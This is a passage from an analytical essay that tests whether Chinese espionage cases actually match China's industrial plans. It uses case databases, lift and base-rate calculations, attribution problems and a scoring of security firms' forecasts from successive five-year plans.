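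A match does not show that the state ordered the theft, either. Eftimiades judged that in about 60 of the first 274 cases, Chinese companies or individuals acted on their own for profit. In perhaps a fifth of these, a government body or state-owned enterprise was clearly the final customer. The other thefts may still fit China's plans, because state support makes stolen secrets in the favoured industries worth more.

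By February 2025 the collection had reached 855 cases. *Inside The Massive PRC Intelligence Machine Working On US Soil* (Cooper, 2025) reports that Eftimiades tied half of them to the Ministry of State Security and almost 30% to the army. In 2018 he had found a nearly equal split between four groups of organisations, including state-owned enterprises and private companies. China's methods may have changed, or different kinds of case may have become public. Phillips (2025), reviewing the second edition of Eftimiades's book, wrote that Chinese espionage was once scattershot, almost opportunistic, and now follows more focused priorities. Testing this would require the share of matching cases for each year, but the 73% is a single figure for two decades.

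The biggest gap in Eftimiades's data, as he acknowledges, is that he doesn't know whether his 595 cases of operations against the United States represent 90% or 10% of the total. If they represent 10%, even a modest difference between the spies who get caught and those who don't could change the result.

### Market leaders in dual-use industries

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) compares the industries that spies targeted with industries in general. The two economists, at Harvard and Berkeley, were mainly interested in the damage to American companies. They searched court records for prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, checked about 3,000 Justice Department web pages by hand, and added cases from think tanks, journalists, scholars, news reports and security companies. They counted thefts of pricing strategies and business plans,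 but not breaches that exposed only customer data.

They found 164 attempts and attributed 129 of them (79%) to China. The thief delivered the information in 126 of the 164. Semiconductors were the most frequent target, and plastics, pharmaceuticals and aircraft manufacturing also recurred. More than three quarters of the incidents took place in industries that thieves targeted more than once.

Kao and Tadepalli classified the victims using the four-digit codes of the Standard Industrial Classification, an American system that divides the economy into narrow industries. Of the codes with at least one incident, 88% were dual-use, compared with 47% of all codes. Military value therefore seems to help attract spies, or at least to make them more likely to be caught. The comparison gives an industry with one incident the same weight as semiconductors, and it includes the fifth of incidents that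 the researchers did not attribute to China. The researchers also did not record whether a Chinese plan listed each industry, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether the targets match the plans.

Kao and Tadepalli also compared victims with other companies in the same industry. They could identify the victim in 130 incidents, which involved 142 companies, 108 of them publicly listed at some point or subsidiaries of listed companies. In over half the cases they could rank, the victim was one of the three largest listed companies by revenue in its four-digit industry. When they used broader, three-digit industries, the victims' ranks were spread much more evenly. The difference suggests that spies go after leaders in narrow fields, since a company can lead the world in one type of component but rank far lower in electronics as a whole.

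The known victims would tend to be large even if thieves chose at random, because large companies have more staff to notice a theft and more lawyers to pursue it. The ranking also leaves out universities, government laboratories and private companies that were never listed on a stock market, so it would usually omit a national AI lab.

Some incidents have no obvious connection to a national plan. A manager at the Chinese plant of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker, gave the company's pricing strategy to a competitor in Zhejiang. A technical director at the paint company Valspar copied trade secrets to take to a new job in Shanghai, but his new employer was Japanese, and the police arrested him before he could deliver them. Kao and Tadepalli consider his method typical of many cases, in which an insider downloads files in return for money and a job in China.

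Most of their paper is about what happened to the victims afterwards. They compared each targeted company's revenue and research spending with those of untargeted companies in the same industry, from four years before the theft began to ten years after. Both fell by roughly 40% within five years. Companies that fended off an attempt had no such decline, which makes it more likely that the thefts caused the losses. Revenue fell only at companies that had claimed above-median damages, and it fell most sharply in industries that spent relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli infer that theft hurts most when a company depends on a few established technologies it can't easily replace.

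If the thefts advanced China's industrial plans, Chinese companies should have gained ground in the affected sectors. American exports in those sectors fell by about 60% over ten years, but Chinese exports dipped and then recovered, with no net gain. The trade figures therefore provide no extra support for a link between the plans and the thefts. The plans may still have motivated the thefts, since a state can steal a design and fail to use it, or use it only at home.

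The researchers acknowledge that they see only cases that someone detected and reported. The authorities' focus also shifted over the period. Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act partly out of concern about France. People of Chinese descent made up 17% of defendants under the Act between 1997 and 2008, and 52% between 2009 and 2015. Chinese theft probably increased in those years, but so did the government's interest in it, and we can't tell from the court records how much each contributed to the rise.

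### How much Chinese espionage concerns technology?

Roughly four fifths of the known Chinese espionage cases against the United States were aimed at technology. CSIS lists 224 publicly reported incidents since 2000. Where it could identify the aim, the target was commercial technology in 54% of incidents, military technology in 29%, and information on civilian agencies or politicians in 17%. The list excludes attempts to smuggle controlled goods to China and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property, so including them would raise the technology share. The share is similar in Eftimiades's early cases, which do include smuggling: illegal exports and trade secret theft together make up 77.5%.

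Both figures probably overstate the share. A company that loses a trade secret can go to the police, and any trial is public. A foreign ministry that discovers hackers in its email may prefer to keep quiet, and it can rarely put them on trial even when it knows who they are.

Political targets are more prominent in data on cyberattacks worldwide. MERICS analysed EuRepoC, a European research consortium's database of cyber incidents. It lists 240 attacks from 2005 to 2023 that are attributed to China, more than for any other country. These attacks account for 1,120 of the 6,335 recorded victims. State institutions were the most frequent target of the Chinese attacks, at 32%. Companies, scientific institutions and critical infrastructure were also important targets, and the defence, energy and telecommunications industries stood out.

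The other 68% doesn't measure technology theft, because companies can hold political secrets and a government laboratory may hold weapon designs. More than 78% of the Chinese attacks from 2005 to 2021 aimed to steal data, compared with 60% of the Russian ones, but "data" includes diplomats' emails as well as chip designs. The EuRepoC figures therefore don't give a share for technology theft that can be compared with the American figures. They do show that industrial plans don't cover the largest single group of victims.

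MERICS nonetheless concludes that China's targets mirror its leaders' priorities, "such as those outlined in the Five-Year Plan", but it doesn't count how many do. Its examples include dissidents, patent holders and the other side in international negotiations, so its definition of priorities is much broader than a list of industries. Some attacks tracked current events instead. One group targeted the carmaker Daimler in 2018, a day after the company cut its profit forecast because of tension between China and the United States. The same year, Chinese hackers scanned networks in Alaska shortly before an Alaskan trade delegation left for China.

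The study is more careful about attribution, the judgement of who carried out an intrusion. MERICS calls a match with a government's known goals the weakest basis for attribution and warns that relying on it can skew the data. If a security company blames China partly because the victim makes chips, a later count of Chinese intrusions will include many chip makers. MERICS therefore used only hacks that several security companies had attributed to China, or that a democratic government had attributed to China with reasons given. This reduces the problem but doesn't show how each company reached its verdict.

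| Source | Cases | Comparison | Result | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | 141 victims of one group, 2006–2013 | Victims' industries with the 12th five-year plan | At least 4 of 7 industries | Other Chinese groups; few victims outside English-speaking countries |
| Hickey | US trade secret charges, 2015–2019 (number not given) | Charges with Made in China 2025 | At least 8 of 10 sectors | Share of thefts inside those sectors; thefts beyond US jurisdiction |
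| Eftimiades | 595 cases against the US, to 2020 | Targeted technologies with three sets of Chinese plans | 435 cases (73%) | Undetected cases; other countries |
| Kao and Tadepalli | 164 incidents against US firms, 79% of them Chinese, to 2024 | Targeted industries with all industries; victims with other listed firms | 88% dual-use against 47%; over half among the top three in their industry | Whether a plan listed the industry; undetected cases |
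| MERICS | 240 Chinese cyberattacks worldwide, 2005–2023 | Types of target; no count against plans | State institutions 32% of targets | Insider theft; attacks without firm attribution |
| CSIS | 224 incidents against the US since 2000 | Aims of the spies; no count against plans | 83% sought commercial or military technology | Other countries; smuggling; private lawsuits |

These sources overlap too much to count as six separate confirmations. Kao and Tadepalli drew on a CSIS compilation and Justice Department announcements, and Eftimiades reviewed hundreds of American indictments. The same well-documented prosecutions, such as those over jet engines and Micron's memory chips, can therefore support several of the results.

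The totals also depend on what counts as one incident. CSIS lists Mandiant's discovery of 115 American victims as a single incident, and gives the same weight to one engineer who walked out with a hard drive. If it had listed each victim separately, one army unit in Shanghai would account for about a third of the Chinese espionage on its list.

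## Is the match closer than chance would produce?

Eftimiades found that 73% of his cases of Chinese espionage matched a Chinese plan. Whether 73% is high depends on the base rate, which is how often a match would occur if spies ignored the plans. Lift compares the two figures by dividing the share of known targets that have some feature by the share of all possible targets that have it. A lift of 1 means the feature predicts nothing. If China's plans covered 73% of the technologies worth stealing, Eftimiades's result would have a lift of 1.

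Nobody seems to have measured what share of possible targets China's plans cover, but *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) provides a rough substitute. To identify the Chinese companies the plan affected, Branstetter and Li searched the annual reports of 3,486 listed companies from 2015 to 2018. They found that 1,120 companies, or 32%, mentioned Made in China 2025 and expected to benefit from it. If China's plans also covered 32% of all possible targets, a 73% match would be a lift of 2.3.

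That estimate is probably too high. The 73% covers three sets of documents and the 32% only one. For Made in China 2025 alone, Eftimiades's figure is "more than half", which lowers the lift to about 1.6. The 32% is also a share of all listed companies, including banks and supermarkets that have little technology to steal, and nearly all the companies that mentioned the plan were manufacturers. If two thirds of the listed companies were manufacturers (an assumption), about 48% of manufacturers mentioned the plan, and the lift is barely above 1. But companies may have exaggerated their ties to the plan. They cited it as the reason for only 109 of the nearly 286,000 subsidies they itemised by 2018. The same espionage cases can therefore suggest a strong link or none, depending on what counts as a possible target.

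### Twenty industries out of thirty

Mandiant's APT1 report raises the same problem on a smaller scale. APT1's victims came from 20 industries, including at least four of the seven in the 12th five-year plan. If there were 30 industry categories, each of the plan's seven industries matched a different category, and the hackers picked their 20 at random, they would hit 20 × 7 ÷ 30 = 4.7 of the plan's industries on average, so four would be slightly fewer than expected by chance.

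The hypergeometric distribution gives the chance of each score. It applies when someone draws items from a fixed set without putting any back. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the chance that exactly k of the plan's seven industries are among the 20 that the hackers hit is:

C(20, k) × C(10, 7 − k) ÷ C(30, 7)

Hackers choosing 20 of the 30 categories at random would hit at least four of the plan's seven industries about 86% of the time. There are 2,035,800 ways to choose seven categories from 30. Exactly four of the seven are among the 20 that the hackers hit in 581,400 of these, five in 697,680, six in 387,600 and all seven in 77,520, for a total of 1,744,200.

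The answer depends heavily on the assumed total:

| Industry categories in all (assumed) | Plan industries hit on average | Chance of hitting at least four |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.6 | 99% |
| 30 | 4.7 | 86% |
| 40 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 60 | 2.3 | 16% |
| 100 | 1.4 | 3% |

Mandiant's result starts to look surprising only with 80 or more categories. Even so, the lower rows of the table overstate how surprising the match would be, because with 100 narrow categories, the group's 141 victims would probably have fallen into more than 20 of them, and a label as broad as "new materials" would have covered several.

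With 30 categories, it would have been hard to detect even a group that followed the plan closely. Only a perfect score of seven, which happens by chance about 4% of the time, would have passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

A count of targeted sectors reveals less when spies target almost all of them. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Pusztaszeri 2025) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that in 2022 Chinese groups targeted "nearly all 39 global industry sectors" it tracked. If "nearly all" means 37, any ten of those sectors would include at least eight that the groups had targeted. Hickey's eight of ten came from criminal charges and used broader sectors, so the comparison is loose, but the same score would be unremarkable in data like CrowdStrike's. Kao and Tadepalli quote an even stronger claim from a 2011 report by McAfee, which sells security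 software. The report's lead author was convinced that hackers had compromised, or soon would compromise, every sizeable company with valuable secrets. If that were true, every plan would have a lift of 1, meaning that it matched the targeting no better than chance.

Loose matching makes the plans seem to cover even more. Pusztaszeri counts oil and gas among the core sectors of Made in China 2025, although the plan doesn't include them. Chinese hackers took the personal details of an estimated 78 million people from the health insurer Anthem, and an analyst could count that theft as a match for the plan's medical sector. Pusztaszeri offers a better explanation, which is that such data help China find American officials with money or health problems whom it might recruit.

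Counting thefts rather than sectors is the best way to address the problem of breadth, because thieves target some industries repeatedly. The count would also have to cover industries that the plans leave out. CrowdStrike (2015) came close with an infographic showing how many Chinese groups were known to target each of the main industries in the 13th five-year plan, from 10 to 28. It didn't give equivalent numbers for other industries, so a reader can't tell whether 28 is high.

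### Other countries' lists

In a 2013 blog post, *Mandiant's APT1 "Mission" problem*, Jeffrey Carr objected that other governments want the same technologies as China. His company, Taia Global, had compared the research priorities of 13 states and found that at least six of them valued certain technologies. He argued that China's interest in energy research does not show that China was behind a break-in at an energy company, because France, Germany and Russia also fund such research and have engaged in industrial espionage.

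The table compares some of his lists with the seven industries of China's 12th plan. The counts come from a rough reading of the labels. For example, "life sciences" is a close match for biotechnology, and "nanotechnology" is a loose match for new materials.

| Country | Research priorities listed by Carr | Close matches with the 12th plan | Including loose matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | energy; robotics; information and telecommunications; nanotechnology; life sciences; environment | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
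| France | energy; biotechnology; information technology; space; transportation | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| South Korea | manufacturing; nanotechnology; semiconductors; transportation; chemicals | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Israel | telecommunications; medicine; chemistry; information technology; biotechnology; nanotechnology | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Pakistan | telecommunications; agriculture; medicine; education | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

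Depending on which four of the seven industries APT1 had targeted, its victims might have fitted Russia's list just as well.

Carr suspected that professional hackers were stealing secrets and selling them to any buyer. For APT1 that now looks unlikely, since American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers in 2014. But his point about the lists doesn't depend on that suspicion. He thought a company could use research priorities to work out which of its files were at risk, but only if someone studied the priorities in much more detail than a five-year plan offers. Taia Global was developing a product to do this, so he had a commercial reason to find the plans too coarse.

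In more recent data, many attackers share the same targets. *A Relevance Model for Threat-Centric Ranking of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2024) used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups, to count the groups from all countries that target each US sector. It found 33 for information technology, 17 for health care and 14 each for energy and the defence industry. Claims Journal (2026) describes Russian, Iranian and North Korean groups and ordinary criminals targeting technology companies. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2025), which traced ten years of sophisticated hacking campaigns across 154 countries, found that governments and businesses were consistently the main targets.

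*Who spies on whom?* (Akoto, 2024) found that online economic espionage tends to be more common between countries that make similar products. A state may therefore steal mostly in industries it already has. Industrial plans often promote those industries too, so the thefts could match the plan even if it did not guide them.

One reader of Carr's post replied that he had seen little evidence of other countries stealing industrial secrets online on a large scale. Carr pointed to public examples and to conversations with retired intelligence officers from five or six countries, but these didn't establish the scale of the theft. The reader's doubt was reasonable, because many states may want a technology while only a few steal it often.

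Overlap is also a bigger problem for attribution than for prediction. If five states want a company's chip designs, the company can't tell who broke in just from the fact that the designs were taken. It still has good reason to expect a break-in, perhaps more than if only China were interested. But China's plan would have added little to that expectation, because the company could have formed it from the French or South Korean list, or from knowing that its designs were valuable.

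### Attribution that relies on the plan

MERICS warned against blaming a government for hacks merely because they suit its goals, but its own study shows how easily the reasoning becomes circular. It excluded hacks that lacked an independent attribution, then described how well the remaining targets, such as naval research at universities, suited Beijing's interests. It concluded that all of this supported the argument that the hackers had ties to the state. The study thus uses the match with Beijing's interests both as evidence that the state was involved and as a finding about what the state wants.

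Similarly, according to Carr, Mandiant's report included a table of six kinds of evidence linking APT1 to a Chinese army unit, one of which was that the group targeted industries in the five-year plan. That targeting is independent evidence of the unit's priorities only if the other five kinds of evidence are enough to link APT1 to the unit.

Wendy Nather's 2013 Security Boulevard post, *Exercises left to the reader*, suggests an innocent alternative for each of Mandiant's assumptions about APT1. For instance, the targeted industries might be on many countries' lists, and the match with China a coincidence. But Mandiant also had evidence of Chinese internet addresses, keyboards set to simplified Chinese, and three hackers who seemed to work together in the same area as the Chinese military unit it linked to APT1. Nather argued that a sceptic would need several unlikely things to be true at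 once to explain all this without China. The case against APT1 therefore doesn't depend on the match with China's five-year plan.

The same is true of cases that ended in a conviction with evidence about the people involved, such as that of Yanjun Xu. For the hundreds of intrusions in the databases, the public often can't tell how much weight the investigators gave to the victim's industry. Requiring several security companies to agree, as MERICS did, helps less if they all treat a match with the same plan as evidence of who was responsible. A researcher could address this by repeating the count with only the cases in which the attribution would stand whatever the victim's industry.

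### Thefts that never reach the record

A theft becomes public only if someone detects it and then chooses to report or prosecute it. If thefts in listed industries are more likely to become public, the known cases overstate the match with the plans. If they were twice as likely, then of every 100 known cases, the 73 that match a plan would represent 73 thefts, while the other 27 would represent 54. The true share of matching thefts would be 73 out of 127, or 57%. Nobody knows the real ratio, and thefts in listed industries could even be less likely to become public if spies take more care when they steal what their leaders want most.

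The number of known cases has depended heavily on official attention. Dreyfuss and Lobel's *Economic Espionage as Reality or Rhetoric* describes a growing number of investigations, indictments and convictions under the Economic Espionage Act, along with large FBI efforts to warn companies about trade secret theft. *FBI warns of evolving tactics in trade secret theft and economic espionage*, by the law firm Steptoe, reports another rise in prosecutions and links it to the government again treating such theft as a national security matter. Cases with a military angle presumably get the most attention.

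By 2021 the Justice Department had brought more than 70 cases under its China Initiative, but some of the charges didn't involve theft. Kao and Tadepalli note that prosecutors sometimes charged academics with grant fraud or hiding foreign ties without direct evidence that technology had changed hands. In January 2022 the department dropped all its charges against one of these academics, MIT professor Gang Chen, and it ended the initiative a month later. A tally that treated every charge as espionage would count such academics as matches whenever their research field appeared in a plan.

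Reports of hacking have a similar bias. The Strategist's *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise* counts only about 40 publicly reported state-sponsored espionage operations from 2014 to 2016 and hundreds since, and gives reasons to think the real number is higher. Some of the increase must reflect more hacking, but more companies were also looking for it. Catalogues of hackers also omit other kinds of theft. The 2024 count linked none of the groups in MITRE ATT&CK to American food and agriculture, although thieves working for Chinese interests took seeds from DuPont and Monsanto.

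Even researchers looking for the same kind of case find very different numbers. Kao and Tadepalli collected 164 incidents, while two other recent studies of trade secret theft used 52 and 72. A larger collection makes the result less likely to depend on how one source selects cases, but it still can't include thefts that nobody noticed.

### What the dual-use figures add

Kao and Tadepalli's comparison of dual-use industries with all industries does include a base rate. Dual-use industries make up 88% of targeted industries and 47% of all industries, so the lift is 1.9 (88% divided by 47%).

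A dual-use industry was about eight times as likely as other industries to have a known incident, a larger difference than the lift suggests. Let T be the share of all industries with at least one known incident. The share is 0.88T ÷ 0.47, or 1.87T, among dual-use industries and 0.12T ÷ 0.53, or 0.23T, among the rest. The lift is much smaller than eight because nearly half of all industries are dual-use. Even if every targeted industry had been dual-use, the lift would have been only 1 ÷ 0.47, or 2.1.

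This is evidence that thieves do not choose industries at random. For selection bias to explain the whole gap, thefts from dual-use industries would have to be about eight times as likely as other thefts to enter the public record. Prosecutors' interest in national security could explain part of the gap, but an eightfold bias would be very large.

It is not evidence about a published plan, however. Suppose there are 100 industries, 47 of them dual-use, and a plan lists 30 of those 47. Spies who have never seen the plan pick 25 industries, 22 of them dual-use. Since the plan lists 64% of the dual-use industries, about 14 of the 22 will be on it. Those 14 are 56% of the spies' targets, while the plan covers 30% of all industries, so the plan also has a lift of 1.9. Comparing listed with unlisted dual-use industries would show that the plan had no influence, because the spies targeted both groups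 at the same rate.

China's actual plans include many technologies with military uses, so the same thing could easily happen in real data. If it did, a company could judge its risk without the plan by asking whether an army would want its product.

### Documents, buyers and dates

Individual cases can provide evidence that counts of industries can't. Investigators sometimes know which files a thief took, and if those files contain exactly what a named state project lacks, the theft is hard to explain by chance. The Jiangsu officers' pursuit of jet-engine designs is the strongest example.

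According to MERICS, Chinese hackers often examine data on the victim's network and remove only what they need. The group Winnti took only technical documentation, source code and the certificates that companies use to show that their software is genuine. The documentation and source code suggest an interest in the technology, but the certificates are more ambiguous because hackers can use them to disguise malicious software and break into other companies.

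An identified buyer or user is also strong evidence. Fujian Jinhua seemed to be one in the Micron case until a judge acquitted the company. MERICS mentions a chip executive who went on trial in South Korea on charges of stealing Samsung's secrets to build a factory in China. But such cases are rare. Kao and Tadepalli could name a publicly traded company as a suspect in only 27 of their 164 incidents, and in most incidents they could identify no suspect company. Many of the thieves planned to start their own business or pass the secrets to a small firm, which fits private greed at least as well as national policy.

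A rise in thefts from an industry after it was added to a plan could also be evidence of a link. ASPI's *Repository of Cases*, a database from the institute that publishes The Strategist, notes that 13 of the APT1 campaign's 16 break-ins at information technology organisations happened between 2010 and 2012. It suggests that the rise "may be closely tied" to the 12th five-year plan. But the plan started in 2011, and most of the group's attacks on other industries also seem to have come after 2010. The group may have grown, or older traces may have disappeared before Mandiant looked for them. The evidence would be more convincing if attacks had increased more in the plan's seven industries than in the others.

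These cases make it very unlikely that all the matches are coincidences. But they can't show how often a plan would have correctly predicted the victim, because the best-documented thefts are also the ones people remember and retell.

### A study that could settle the question

A proper test would start with the text of a new plan. Researchers who had not seen the espionage cases would sort industries into listed and unlisted on the day the plan was published, and would not change the classification afterwards. This would prevent anyone from deciding later that steel is a new material or that oil and gas belong in Made in China 2025.

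They would then pair each listed industry with an unlisted one of similar size, research spending and military usefulness, and follow both for five years. They would count failed attempts as well as successful thefts, and leave out any case whose attribution relied on the victim's industry. Each time China issued a new plan, they could check whether thefts rose in the industries it added and fell in those it dropped.

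The researchers would also need placebos, which are lists that should have no effect on Chinese spies. The plans of France, Russia and South Korea would work well. If South Korea's list predicted Chinese thefts as accurately as China's own, China's list would indicate only which technologies are valuable everywhere.

If half of the comparable industries were on the list, such a study would need about 85 independent thefts to have an 80% chance of detecting a lift of 1.3, and nearly 200 for a lift of 1.2. Kao and Tadepalli attribute 129 incidents to China, so their data could reveal a moderate effect but might miss a small one, especially since some incidents belong to the same campaign.

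Economists have already used much of this design for another purpose. Cen, Fos and Jiang (2022), in *Shareholders and stakeholders*, studied how four Chinese five-year plans, issued from 2001 to 2016, affected American companies. They recorded which industries each plan encouraged and used the industries it did not explicitly encourage as controls. They found no sign that the American industries had been declining beforehand. In a later version, *How Do U.S. Firms Withstand Foreign Industrial Policies?*, they report that output in the corresponding American industries fell by 3.6% in the five years after a plan included them. The plans are therefore narrow enough to leave researchers some industries for comparison.

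Cen and colleagues counted an industry as encouraged only if its subsidies also grew by more than the median in the five years after the plan. That helped them exclude empty promises, but this condition would not suit a test of prediction because nobody could have known those subsidies when the plan came out. A study of espionage would have to use the plan's text alone.

No published study seems to have tested espionage in this way. The nearest large one, *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage* (Yoo and Lee, 2026), examined whether export sanctions lead to hacking. It used 747,716 observations from 2001 to 2020, each covering one country's behaviour towards another in one year, and found that countries under export sanctions were more likely to spy online on the countries that had imposed them. Because it compared pairs of countries, it can't show whether the spies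 preferred chip makers to shipyards, or whether a plan had listed either.

Researchers could get a first answer by combining existing data. Kao and Tadepalli gave each targeted industry a four-digit code, and Cen and colleagues recorded which industries four successive plans encouraged, using a different four-digit system. After converting one set of codes into the other, researchers could compare how often listed and unlisted industries with military uses were targeted. The data would still mostly cover thefts that American authorities and companies had noticed, but the comparison would at least have a base rate.

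## Have forecasts made from the plans come true?

Security companies and think tanks have used each recent five-year plan to predict which industries Chinese hackers would attack next. Because they wrote before the attacks, they could not adjust their reading of the plan to match who was attacked. But only a handful of these forecasts exist, and several come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they predict.

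### CrowdStrike's eleven sectors

CrowdStrike made the most detailed forecast, for the 13th plan, which covered 2016 to 2020. Defense One's *Report outlines cyber activity from top U.S. adversaries* (2016) summarised the company's findings that February. Party leaders had approved the plan in October 2015, but the details were not due until March, so CrowdStrike was working from an outline. In CIO's *China's next five-year plan offers preview of cybersecurity targets*, Adam Meyers, the company's vice president of intelligence, called the previous plan "effectively a road-map of everything China was going to target".

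CrowdStrike predicted one change, that attacks would increase in areas such as agriculture, healthcare and alternative energy. These areas mattered to China's growing middle class, and CrowdStrike thought Chinese technology lagged most in them. The company also divided the plan into eleven sectors and listed probable targets in each.

In the table, a sector is a hit if at least one publicly known Chinese intrusion there took place at least partly between 2016 and 2020. Thefts by insiders don't count, because CrowdStrike was predicting hacking. "Too vague" means the prediction could hardly have failed.

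| Sector | Some of the expected targets | Example from 2016–2020 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | nuclear and clean-energy technology; oil contracts | In 2019 the US government warned energy companies of a Chinese hacking campaign | Hit |
| Transport | high-speed rail bids; electric cars; airline passenger records | Hackers working for Hainan's state security department sought information that would help Chinese firms win rail contracts | Hit |
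| Government | foreign ministries; think tanks; elections | Many | Too vague |
| Defence and law enforcement | naval weapons; drones; personnel files | Hackers took plans for a submarine-launched missile from a US Navy contractor in 2018 | Hit |
| Technology | chips; source code; popular apps | APT10 targeted computer processor technology | Hit |
| Telecommunications | mobile carriers | Hackers collected call records from carriers in several countries | Hit, but the motive is disputed |
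| Finance | economic policy; trade agreements; market rules | Army hackers took data on about 145 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax in 2017 | Hit, but not on the expected targets |
| Healthcare | drug formulas; health insurance systems | Hackers probed vaccine developers in 2020 | Hit |
| Manufacturing | construction and engineering know-how | Many | Too vague |
| Media | censorship; outlets in Taiwan and Hong Kong | I-Soon attacked a dissident newspaper's website in 2016 | Hit |
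| Agriculture | crop and meat research; pesticide formulas | None widely reported | Not seen |

CrowdStrike was right about eight of the nine sectors clear enough to judge. But by its own count, Chinese groups were already active in all eleven sectors when it made the forecast. Someone who predicted continued activity in those sectors without knowing about the plan would have done equally well.

Some details of CrowdStrike's forecast are more impressive than its list of sectors. Few people would have guessed that hackers would seek railway bids, although the Hainan campaign began in 2011, so the hackers may have been seeking them before the forecast. CrowdStrike got the details wrong in finance, where it expected spies to want trade policy and market regulations. The Equifax hackers took names, birth dates and social security numbers, which are more useful for identifying people than for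 running an economy.

CrowdStrike did worse at predicting an increase in attacks, which is a harder test. Attacks on healthcare probably did rise in 2020, but because of the pandemic. For alternative energy, the evidence includes a July 2020 indictment of two Chinese hackers, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi. The Standard's *US charges Chinese hackers Li Xiaoyu Dong Jiazhi* mentions solar engineering among the things they stole, but the charges cover more than a decade, so they don't show a rise after 2016. In agriculture, the best-known case of the period involved an insider, a Monsanto employee who left in 2017 and later admitted conspiring to steal farming software for China's benefit. ITIF considers insiders the most damaging route for Chinese espionage, so a forecast limited to hacking can miss the most serious thefts.

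CrowdStrike's forecast also has no entry for artificial intelligence. China published a national AI plan about a year and a half later, in July 2017, and in 2020 Li and Dong broke into a British AI company, according to The Nation Thailand's *U.S. accuses China of sponsoring criminal hackers targeting covid-19 vaccine research*. They also stole video game software, which the forecast did not list separately among its eleven sectors.

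### A forecast that could not fail

In July 2016 the Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology (ICIT), a Washington think tank, published a much bolder forecast in *China's Espionage Dynasty*. Scott and Spaniel (2016) claimed to see a culture of theft in "virtually every line" of the 13th plan. According to *'Techno-pilfering' of IP between the lines of China's five year plan*, they expected China to develop some of the technology it needed but steal most of it.

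A forecast that covers virtually every line of a plan can't be wrong about a sector. The claim that China would steal most of its new technology could be wrong, but testing it would require tracing the origin of thousands of products, which nobody has done. ICIT also expected Australian companies to be among the victims. The indictment of Li and Dong listed Australia along with ten other countries, so this forecast was correct but very easy to get right.

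ICIT doubted the evidence against its forecast, which suggested that Chinese hacking had fallen. In September 2015 the United States and China agreed not to hack each other's companies for commercial gain. The security company FireEye then reported in *Red Line Drawn* that the activity of 72 suspected Chinese groups had been declining since mid-2014. TriplePundit reported that breaches had fallen from between 65 and 75 a month to only a handful. Scott and Spaniel thought it more likely that China had reorganised its hacking than reduced it. Scott told SC Magazine that the hackers had become stealthier and more selective.

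He may have been partly right, since the hackers did get better at hiding. But on this view, any number of attacks would confirm the forecast. TriplePundit called the report "a very good sales document" for the security industry. FireEye's explanation is also a problem for forecasting from plans. The fall began in the middle of the 12th plan, whose priorities had not changed, and FireEye linked it to military reform in China, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure.

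### The 14th plan

QuoIntelligence, a German security company, published *China’s Five-Year Plan* in March 2021, a week after China unveiled the draft of the 14th plan. The company expected more espionage against high-tech firms, above all in semiconductors. It thought quantum computing, self-driving cars, hydrogen cars and green technology could also become bigger targets.

The main prediction seems to have come true. Recorded Future's *2026 State of Security* (2026) found that Chinese hackers targeted semiconductor and manufacturing companies more often in 2025, though it linked this to American export controls as well as to China's wish for self-sufficiency. Little public evidence supports the bolder predictions about quantum computing and hydrogen cars. A well-known theft of fuel-cell research from Volkswagen came to light in 2024 but dates from the early 2010s.

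One forecast about green technology may have come true. Iasiello (2021), in *Renewable Energy in China's Cross Hairs*, also predicted that China would spy on renewable energy companies under the 14th plan. In 2022 the security company Proofpoint reported that Chinese hackers had targeted manufacturers that maintain wind turbines in the South China Sea. The motive is uncertain because China claims most of that sea and would want to know who was working there. Iasiello also noted that China already led the world in wind and solar production, and believed it would steal to keep its lead. But if both a lead and a shortage are reasons to steal, then any sector in a plan is a likely target.

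In 2021, QuoIntelligence listed AI among the 14th plan's key sectors but didn't name it as a likely target. It expected hackers to be more interested in hydrogen cars. From September 2023, a Chinese group that Google calls UNC6508 spied on North American research centres, and AI was among the subjects it looked for. CrowdStrike had missed AI in 2016 because its forecast came before the national AI plan, but by 2021 the priority was public.

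### Vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. About two weeks later, according to the indictment of Li and Dong, the pair were looking for ways into American companies working on vaccines. FDAnews' *DOJ Charges Chinese Hackers for Trying to Steal COVID-19 Research* reports that they probed a Maryland company between 25 and 27 January, about a week after it had announced its vaccine research, and searched for weaknesses at a Massachusetts company on 27 January. On 1 February they turned to a California company that had announced its work the day before.

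The Justice Department alleges that another hacker, Xu Zewei, began breaking into American networks in February 2020 on the orders of the Shanghai State Security Bureau. Italy extradited him to the United States in April 2026. His targets included universities, and his instructions covered research on treatments and tests as well as vaccines, according to Nextgov's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state-backed hacker to US* (2026). Li and Dong had their protectors in Guangdong, so two provincial branches of the same ministry had turned to the same subject within weeks of each other. It is unclear whether Li and Dong obtained any vaccine research.

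CrowdStrike's forecast was right at the level of sectors, because its list for healthcare included drug formulas. But nobody could have used the plan to predict that hackers would target the company in California on 1 February, or even that vaccines would matter more than cancer drugs. The company's press release was a much better predictor. Anyone who knew that a pandemic was spreading, and knew who had announced a vaccine, could have drawn up a good list of targets without reading any Chinese government documents.

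The same list would also have predicted the targets of spies from other countries, which had very different industrial policies but faced the same virus. Orrick's *Chinese and Russian Hackers Targeting COVID-19 Vaccine Research* (2020) describes parallel Russian attempts. Becker's Hospital Review reported Google's finding that Charming Kitten, an Iranian group, was attacking medical staff and employees of the World Health Organization.

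A smaller case suggests that COVID-19 was not unique. Cybersecurity Dive reports that UNC6508 searched for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, and that Google's researchers linked the searches to an outbreak in Guangdong in July 2025. By then the group had been inside at least one medical research centre for almost two years. Chinese spies who already have access to a network can search it for something new as soon as they need to, so they may steal things they did not break in to find.

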